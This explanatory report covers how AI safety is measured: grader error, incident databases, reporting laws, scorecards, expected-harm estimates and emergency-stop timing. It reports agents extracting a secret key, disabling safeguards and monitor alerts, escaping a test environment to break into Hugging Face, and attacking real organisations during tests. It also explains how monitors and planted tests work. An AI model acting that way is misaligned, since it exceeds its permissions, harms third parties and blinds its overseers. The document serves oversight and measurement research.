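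The method still makes large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It also can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

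For agents, the important question is often whether they exceed their permission. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed staff tasks and reported 34 and 73 serious flags, respectively. Because the tasks were replayed, neither figure is a rate from live public use. In one flagged case that OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard so it could release unreviewed code.

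The rate depends heavily on how serious an action must be to count. The monitor raised lower-severity flags in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, over 200 times the share with serious flags. Totals can also hide a change in the kind of misbehaviour. Astra had fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for passwords and keys.

### How grader error distorts a low rate

When misbehaviour is rare, a grader that is almost always right can still produce a badly wrong rate. The share of replies it flags is

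(true rate × share of harmful replies caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies wrongly flagged).

Suppose a developer grades a million replies from an old model and a million from a new one, and 100 of the old model's replies and 50 of the new model's are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 2,000.

| | Old model | New model |
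|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the grader flags | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless replies that the grader flags | 500 | 500 |
| Total flagged | 590 | 545 |
| Published rate per 100,000 | 59 | 54.5 |

The old model's published rate is almost six times its true rate, and the new model's published rate is only 8% lower even though harm has halved. A small change in the grader's errors can even reverse the result. If the new model's style caused the grader to wrongly flag 600 harmless replies instead of 500, the total number of flagged replies would be 645, and the developer would report a 9% rise.

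People can correct most of this error by reviewing all 590 flagged replies, which would reveal the 90 that are harmful. The ten that the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are spread among more than 999,000 unflagged replies. A random check of 10,000 of those would have about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

Williams and colleagues say that their graders have been validated but may be imperfect. Their published rates limit how many false alarms there could have been. If the grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 replies for self-harm, at most 3.7 per 100,000 were false alarms, though these could be most of the replies it flagged.

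The highest severity level in OpenAI's monitor for coding agents is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside artificial tests of the monitor, every alarm at that level so far has been false, so counting those alarms would measure only the monitor's mistakes.

### Why a rising incident count is ambiguous

Incident records come closest to measuring the harm that safety programmes exist to reduce. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, is run by a non-profit organisation and records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit an event, and editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group those about the same event.

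Both draw largely on press coverage, so they favour events that journalists can discover and want to write about. A lawsuit over a teenager's death will probably appear, but a faulty system that wrongly refused loans to a thousand people may not, because those people may never learn that AI was involved. Each event also normally counts once, however many people it harmed.

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, an increase of 56%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per million ChatGPT users therefore fell from about 1.5 to 0.8. This rate is only a rough guide, because many of the incidents involved other systems, such as self-driving cars and software for making fake videos.

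More than a billion people now use AI, and no public figure shows how much they use it or for what. The published count depends on three things at once:

published incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that get published.

Suppose AI use grows fivefold and the published count of incidents triples. If journalists have lost interest and the share of incidents they cover has halved, the true number of incidents has grown sixfold and incidents per use have risen by 20%. If public concern has doubled that share, the true number has grown by half and incidents per use have fallen by 70%. The published count can therefore rise while products become safer and more people are harmed.

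The databases are more useful for identifying kinds of harm. A single well-documented case can reveal a safeguard failure that no benchmark tests for, and it remains valuable even if nobody knows how common the failure is.

### What the new reporting laws will count

Two laws now require some developers to report incidents directly. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers companies that train models using the most computing power. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

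The definition is narrow. Only if someone is hurt or killed does it include loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with a model's parameters. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

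In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of essential services. Developers who sign a code of practice should also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

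Neither law has produced a public trend yet. California's first summary, due in 2027, will combine the reports and remove names. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a running total. Early totals will probably be too small to reveal a change in risk, because few companies build such models. A count of zero could simply reflect the narrow definition.

Most public information about 2026 therefore comes from the press and voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. In October, AISI examined why one of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software.

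Under California's law, an event like either of these would probably count as an incident only if the model deceived its developer, somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. The law also places no duty on AISI, because it is a government tester rather than a developer. The official count could therefore omit both cases, even though researchers learned a good deal from them about how agents fail.

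### What aviation does with its reports

Aviation treats learning from incidents and measuring safety as separate tasks. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

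The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA runs the system because people are more willing to confide in an agency that can't punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

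The system has received more than two million reports, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so the count is only a minimum, and it depends partly on how much pilots trust the system. A sudden fall could be more worrying than a rise if it meant people had become afraid to report.

US officials measure aviation safety as the number of accidents per flight hour or departure. Crashes are hard to hide, independent investigators examine them, and airlines record how much they fly. AI has no equivalent rate for most harms. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the result with the chatbot, and only the companies that run chatbots know how many conversations took place.

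The comparison suggests that an AI regulator should not judge companies by how few incidents they report, because a developer that searches its records carefully would look worse than one that doesn't. Confidential reports can instead help other developers prevent the same failure, while the regulator can estimate incident rates from data that companies are less free to withhold.

### What outside researchers can check

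Outsiders can test the safeguards on any model they can use, as FAR.AI did. They can't check AISI's 40-fold improvement, because AISI does not name the two systems. Repeating the Zero Energy runs would require access to the range and to versions of the models without safeguards, which companies give to very few testers. Anyone can read the articles behind a press-based incident record and challenge an entry, but the public can't check confidential reports to a regulator this way.

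Rates measured in real use are the hardest to verify. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it, because users' conversations are private. Its researchers tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in place of the private ones. They had three GPT-5 models write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and graded them.

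The resulting estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The estimates are useful for spotting large problems but too imprecise to confirm a claimed 20% improvement. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before people commonly gave long tasks to agents.

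Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. All these error estimates come from comparisons with OpenAI's private data, so a researcher who applied the same method to another company's model would get a rate but could not tell how accurate it was.

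## Building a scorecard for an AI safety programme

AI companies hold the private data needed to judge their safety work, but much of what they publish about it describes only how much work they do.

### What companies report now

| What companies report | Place in the chain |
|---|---|
| Safety budget, staff and computing power | Spending |
| Frameworks and papers published, evaluations run | Activity count |
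| Safeguards installed, flaws fixed after testing | Output |
| Share of test attacks that monitors catch, time needed to stop a model | Intermediate measure |
| Data lost, money stolen, people hurt | Outcome |

A safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 frameworks and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A count of published frameworks doesn't capture these differences. It also stays the same when a company weakens its framework. Anthropic's earlier framework had put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

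Counting evaluations can be even more misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A scorecard based on the number of evaluations run would have counted those tests as additional safety work.

Staff numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A safety team may shrink because managers have lost interest or because AI now does some of its work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that headcount follows funding cycles and the job market.

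### Grades for whole companies

The best-known attempt to combine such information is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), and the French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

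Only one of the 37 indicators, on major safety incidents and how the company responded, deals mainly with past harm. Ten concern what companies disclose or endorse, including whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they backed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Those ten make up one of six equally weighted domains. Anthropic earned a B+ in that domain and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, so its overall grade is not a good measure of either.

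Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. A grade one full letter higher from one reviewer in one domain would have been about enough to close the gap. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

This edition also added two indicators to the domain for current harms, one on incidents and one on military use of AI. A company's grade in that domain could therefore drop even if its conduct didn't change. Because reviewers grade whole domains, nobody can recalculate the score to exclude the new indicators.

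The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, for its AI Safety Index, it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure. The index is still useful for identifying companies that lack a published framework or a whistleblowing policy. Measuring whether a company's products are causing less harm requires a different kind of scorecard.

### Filling in the card before the programme starts

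In this invented example, a company's AI agents manage customers' files and databases. The company plans to require a person's approval before an agent deletes data or sends it elsewhere. Before introducing the rule, it fills in the following card.

| Step | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Customer data that an agent deletes or exposes without permission |
| Choose the exposure | Tasks completed, counted separately for agents that can alter or send data and agents that can only read it |
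| Record the baseline | 2 million tasks, 40 harmful actions caught, 50 of 100 planted actions detected |
| State the predicted change | From 40 harmful actions per million tasks to fewer than 20 within a year |
| Add a check against gaming | A separate team plants the test actions, and reviewers reread a random sample of tasks that raised no alarm |
| Fix what counts as failure | 20 or more harmful actions per million tasks, or more than 100 in total |

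The harm is deliberately narrow. If the card said "unsafe behaviour", staff could decide after each incident whether it counted.

The prediction should also include what the company expects without the programme. Suppose it plans to switch to a newer model and expects that change alone to lower the rate from 40 to 30. A fall to 28 would be weak evidence that the approval rule works. The company could test the rule more directly by applying it to a randomly chosen half of tasks, at least where a mistake would be easy to undo.

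The card limits both the rate and the total because the company needs to control the risk in each task as well as the overall damage to customers. The company should also decide in advance what makes a result void. For example, if the programme's staff learn which actions are planted, the detection rate is unreliable and the year counts as neither a success nor a failure.

OpenAI already does something similar to the random rereading. It sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen to a closer review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Training runs for its most advanced models and its staff's use of the coding agent Codex skip the first screen, because of the screen's sensitivity, and go straight to the closer review. If the first screen missed 30 harmful actions in a year, there would be a 21% chance that the 5% sample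 contained none of them. The closer review could also overlook the same actions as the screen, so the company needs planted tests as well.

A company has to retest its monitor's detection rate every year, because a monitor can get worse. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A company that kept using last year's detection rate after such an incident would underestimate the number of harmful actions.

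### More harmful actions, but fewer per task

A year later, the invented company's agents have completed 10 million tasks. The monitor has caught 90 harmful actions and detected 75 of the 100 planted ones. Dividing the number caught by the detection rate gives an estimate of the true number of harmful actions, which is 80 in the first year (40 ÷ 0.50) and 120 in the second (90 ÷ 0.75).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
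|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 million | 10 million | +400% |
| Harmful actions caught | 40 | 90 | +125% |
| Estimated harmful actions | 80 | 120 | +50% |
| Estimated harmful actions missed | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Estimated harmful actions per million tasks | 40 | 12 | −70% |

The number caught more than doubled, the estimated total rose by half, and the rate fell by 70%. A critic could accurately quote the first figure, and the company's marketing department could accurately quote the last.

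Each figure suits a different decision. Someone has to investigate every harmful action that the monitor catches, so the company can use the count of 90 to work out how many investigators it needs. The total of 120 helps the company decide whether to take on more work. The rate of 12 per million helps a customer decide whether to give an agent a task, and it is the figure to compare with the prediction.

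If the monitor blocks every action it catches, customers lose data only through the actions it misses, which fell from about 40 to 30. If it only records them after they happen, all 120 actions did damage. The scorecard should therefore show whether the company's monitor blocks actions or only records them.

The rate is well below the limit of 20 per million, but the total is above the limit of 100. The company could sensibly keep the approval rule and restrict growth, since at 12 harmful actions per million tasks it can run about 8.3 million tasks a year before it expects to exceed 100 harmful actions.

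The precision of these estimates depends on the number of planted actions. With 100 a year, the true detection rate could plausibly be 40% to 60% in the first year and 66% to 82% in the second, which puts the estimated total at 67 to 99 in the first year and 109 to 137 in the second. With only 20 a year and the same observed detection rates, the ranges for the total would be 57 to 134 and 101 to 169. These overlap, so the company could not be confident that the total had risen.

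Chance also affects how many harmful actions happen and how many the monitor catches. Allowing for that too, the underlying rate per task fell by between 54% and 81%. The change in the underlying yearly total could be anything from a 3% fall to more than a doubling. The evidence that the rate fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the total rose.

These ranges assume that planted actions are as easy to spot as real ones. If the monitor had improved only at catching planted actions, and still caught half of the real ones, the second year would have had 180 harmful actions, or 18 per million tasks. The rate would have stayed the same if the monitor had caught only 22.5% of real harmful actions in the second year. Detection that poor is possible if the new model hides its misbehaviour better, but it would be far below the 75% in the tests.

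A change in the mix of tasks is a more serious threat to the conclusion. Suppose all 2 million tasks in the first year involved agents that could alter or send data. In the second year only 3 million did, and the other 7 million were harmless jobs such as summarising a document. If the riskier tasks still produced 40 harmful actions per million, there would be 120 in total and 12 per million overall, as in the table, even though the approval rule had achieved nothing. The card therefore counts the two kinds of task separately.

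### Risks that cannot be tracked by counting

The scorecard works because the company has dozens of harmful actions to count. A catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power grid, may never have happened, so nobody can tell from its frequency whether a programme is reducing the risk.

One alternative is to estimate the harm from its components. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply three numbers:

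expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, of which AI has added $125 million.

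If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising each chance to 70% more than doubles that, to about 17%. A model that makes every stage slightly easier can therefore be more dangerous than one would expect from its scores on tests of individual stages.

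Another multiplier adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. The multiplier should apply only to the harm that AI adds, although the notation could be read as applying it to all harm. In the example, a multiplier of 0.3 would cut the added harm from $125 million to $37.5 million. Applying it to the full $225 million would give $67.5 million, which is less than the $100 million expected without AI.

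The method's weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers themselves, for illustration. They take their starting estimate of global cybercrime losses, about $500 billion a year, from other researchers, who consider anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion plausible. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If each of the three numbers in the formula could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be 27 times too high or too low.

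For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to produce a defensible number. This result is useful because it shows which evidence researchers should collect next, and reporting it is more honest than giving a precise figure based on guesses.

An average can also hide the most important kind of risk. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean 100 thefts of $1 million each, or a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. A government might reasonably spend much more to prevent the disaster than to prevent the thefts.

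Expected harm belongs on a scorecard if every input is listed beside it, with its source and the date of its last update. Readers can then see whether the estimate fell because a test showed stronger safeguards or because somebody revised a guess. They can also compare companies that define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm a model could cause, whereas OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one of OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's.

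### Oversight when AI does the research

AI now does part of the work of developing AI, including writing code and running experiments. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this change. Several concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

The gap between how much work AI agents produce and how much people check it can widen even when people do more checking. Suppose a laboratory's agents write 1,000 code changes a week and staff spend 500 hours reviewing them, or 30 minutes each. A year later, the agents write 10,000 changes a week and staff spend 1,000 hours reviewing them, or six minutes each. Review hours have doubled, but the time spent on each change has fallen by 80%.

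Six minutes may be enough for a review if AI tools help or the agents make fewer mistakes. To find out, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking defects in randomly selected AI-written work, along with their severity, the time taken to find them, and the kind of review the work received. If the share of changes that bring serious defects into live systems falls from 1% in the first year to 0.5% in the second, but total changes grow from 1,000 to 10,000 a week, the rate halves while the weekly number of defective changes rises from 10 to 50.

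Another proposal is to instruct an AI model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and record how often the monitors notice. This is a planted test and has the same weakness as the others. A separate metric counts sabotage attempts in real work, and a company could use the detection rate from the planted tests to correct that count.

Other measures show how much depends on oversight. A company can list the actions its AI systems may take without a person's approval, and survey staff on how much AI influenced major decisions such as starting a large training run. If that list grows while defects become more common, the company has a reason to slow down even if nothing has gone badly wrong.

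Companies may resist publishing these figures, which could reveal their research strategy or embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets but would also hide a single company with very weak oversight.

### Timing the emergency stop

A company can also set a performance target for its controls and test them as often as it likes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if the system fails, it refuses all requests for output.

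A September 2026 incident at OpenAI provides a rough baseline. During training, a model gained access to the live internet. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. The run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

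Going from two and a half hours to 35 seconds looks like a 250-fold improvement, but the two figures cover different periods. What matters is

time the model runs unchecked = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part. At September's speeds, detection and the start of the review would still take up to 18 minutes, and the reviewer would then need time to decide. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten a 19-minute total by only about 3%. Faster detection and clear rules about when to stop would help more.

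OpenAI has tested detection by replaying the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to act. But OpenAI already knew what had happened in that incident, and its monitors may be slower to detect a new kind of escape.

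Unannounced drills would be a better test. A team could stage an escape at a random time and measure how long it takes before the model can no longer act. If all of 300 drills succeeded, the failure rate in similar conditions would probably be below 1%. The drills should also check that anything the model started has stopped, because the research process may keep running without the model, as CIOL notes.

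The target needs to be paired with the share of stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, a company could score well by halting jobs at the slightest suspicion, until staff began looking for ways around the system. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many interventions were false alarms.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolated environments. If they never succeed, the barriers may be strong, or the models may not be trying hard enough. To find out which, the company could secretly leave a small, harmless gap in a copy of the system and check whether the models find and report it.

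### The argument that AI security has no meter

Some security experts doubt that numbers like these can show whether an AI system is secure. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the meaning of such a measurement was unsettled. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no such meter exists. Schneier (2026) recommended the report in *On AI Security*.

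The institute argues that AI benchmarks are unreliable even for measuring ability, since models may have seen the questions in training. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents can be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task. The institute also argues that security is a property of a whole system. A model that is good at security tasks, such as finding flaws in software, may itself be easy to attack.

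The institute recommends good process instead of a meter. It compares AI security with software security in 1998, when the industry relied on trying to break into finished programs. Software makers later began to examine code and designs for weaknesses, and eventually to compare their practices with those of other firms. The institute cites as its example the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which its own co-founder, Gary McGraw, helped create. Black Duck, which now runs the model, says the latest edition documents 128 security activities across more than 100 firms.

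The institute is right that no single number can certify an AI system as secure, because an attacker needs only one weakness and the tests may have missed it. But its alternative, like the scorecards it would replace, doesn't show whether a system is secure. McGraw, in *BSIMM*, describes the model as "a reflection of software security", not a guide to achieving it. The model records what firms do, so carrying out all 128 activities doesn't prove that a firm has fewer break-ins.

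The history of computer security doesn't support relying on process alone either. Baker's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* reviews sixty years of attempts to set security standards and test systems against them, and calls the approach "at best a partial success".

A better answer to the sceptics is to measure narrower things. Doctors can't measure health directly, but they measure blood pressure because long studies have linked it to strokes. An AI company can likewise learn whether its monitor catches more planted attacks than last year without measuring security as a whole. The Berkeley result is a reason to check how a model earned its score, but it has little bearing on a count of deleted customer files.

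Yu and colleagues argue that designers can improve benchmarks by borrowing from risk management and measurement theory, which includes stating what a benchmark cannot measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each. It also says that nobody can claim progress without measuring it. OpenAI benefits from being able to claim progress, but the point holds for process too, because a company cannot know that its process is good without evidence of what that process achieves.

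A *safety case* combines process and measurement in a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The company already requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The share of these jobs with an approved case could therefore reach 100% even if the arguments are weak, much as US agencies can authorise weak systems.

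The quality of a safety argument depends on whether a test could prove it wrong. A drill can refute a claim like "our monitors will raise an alert within 30 minutes of an escape", but not one like "we have a strong safety culture". A company could publish how many of its claims it tested during the year, how many failed, and which jobs it stopped as a result.
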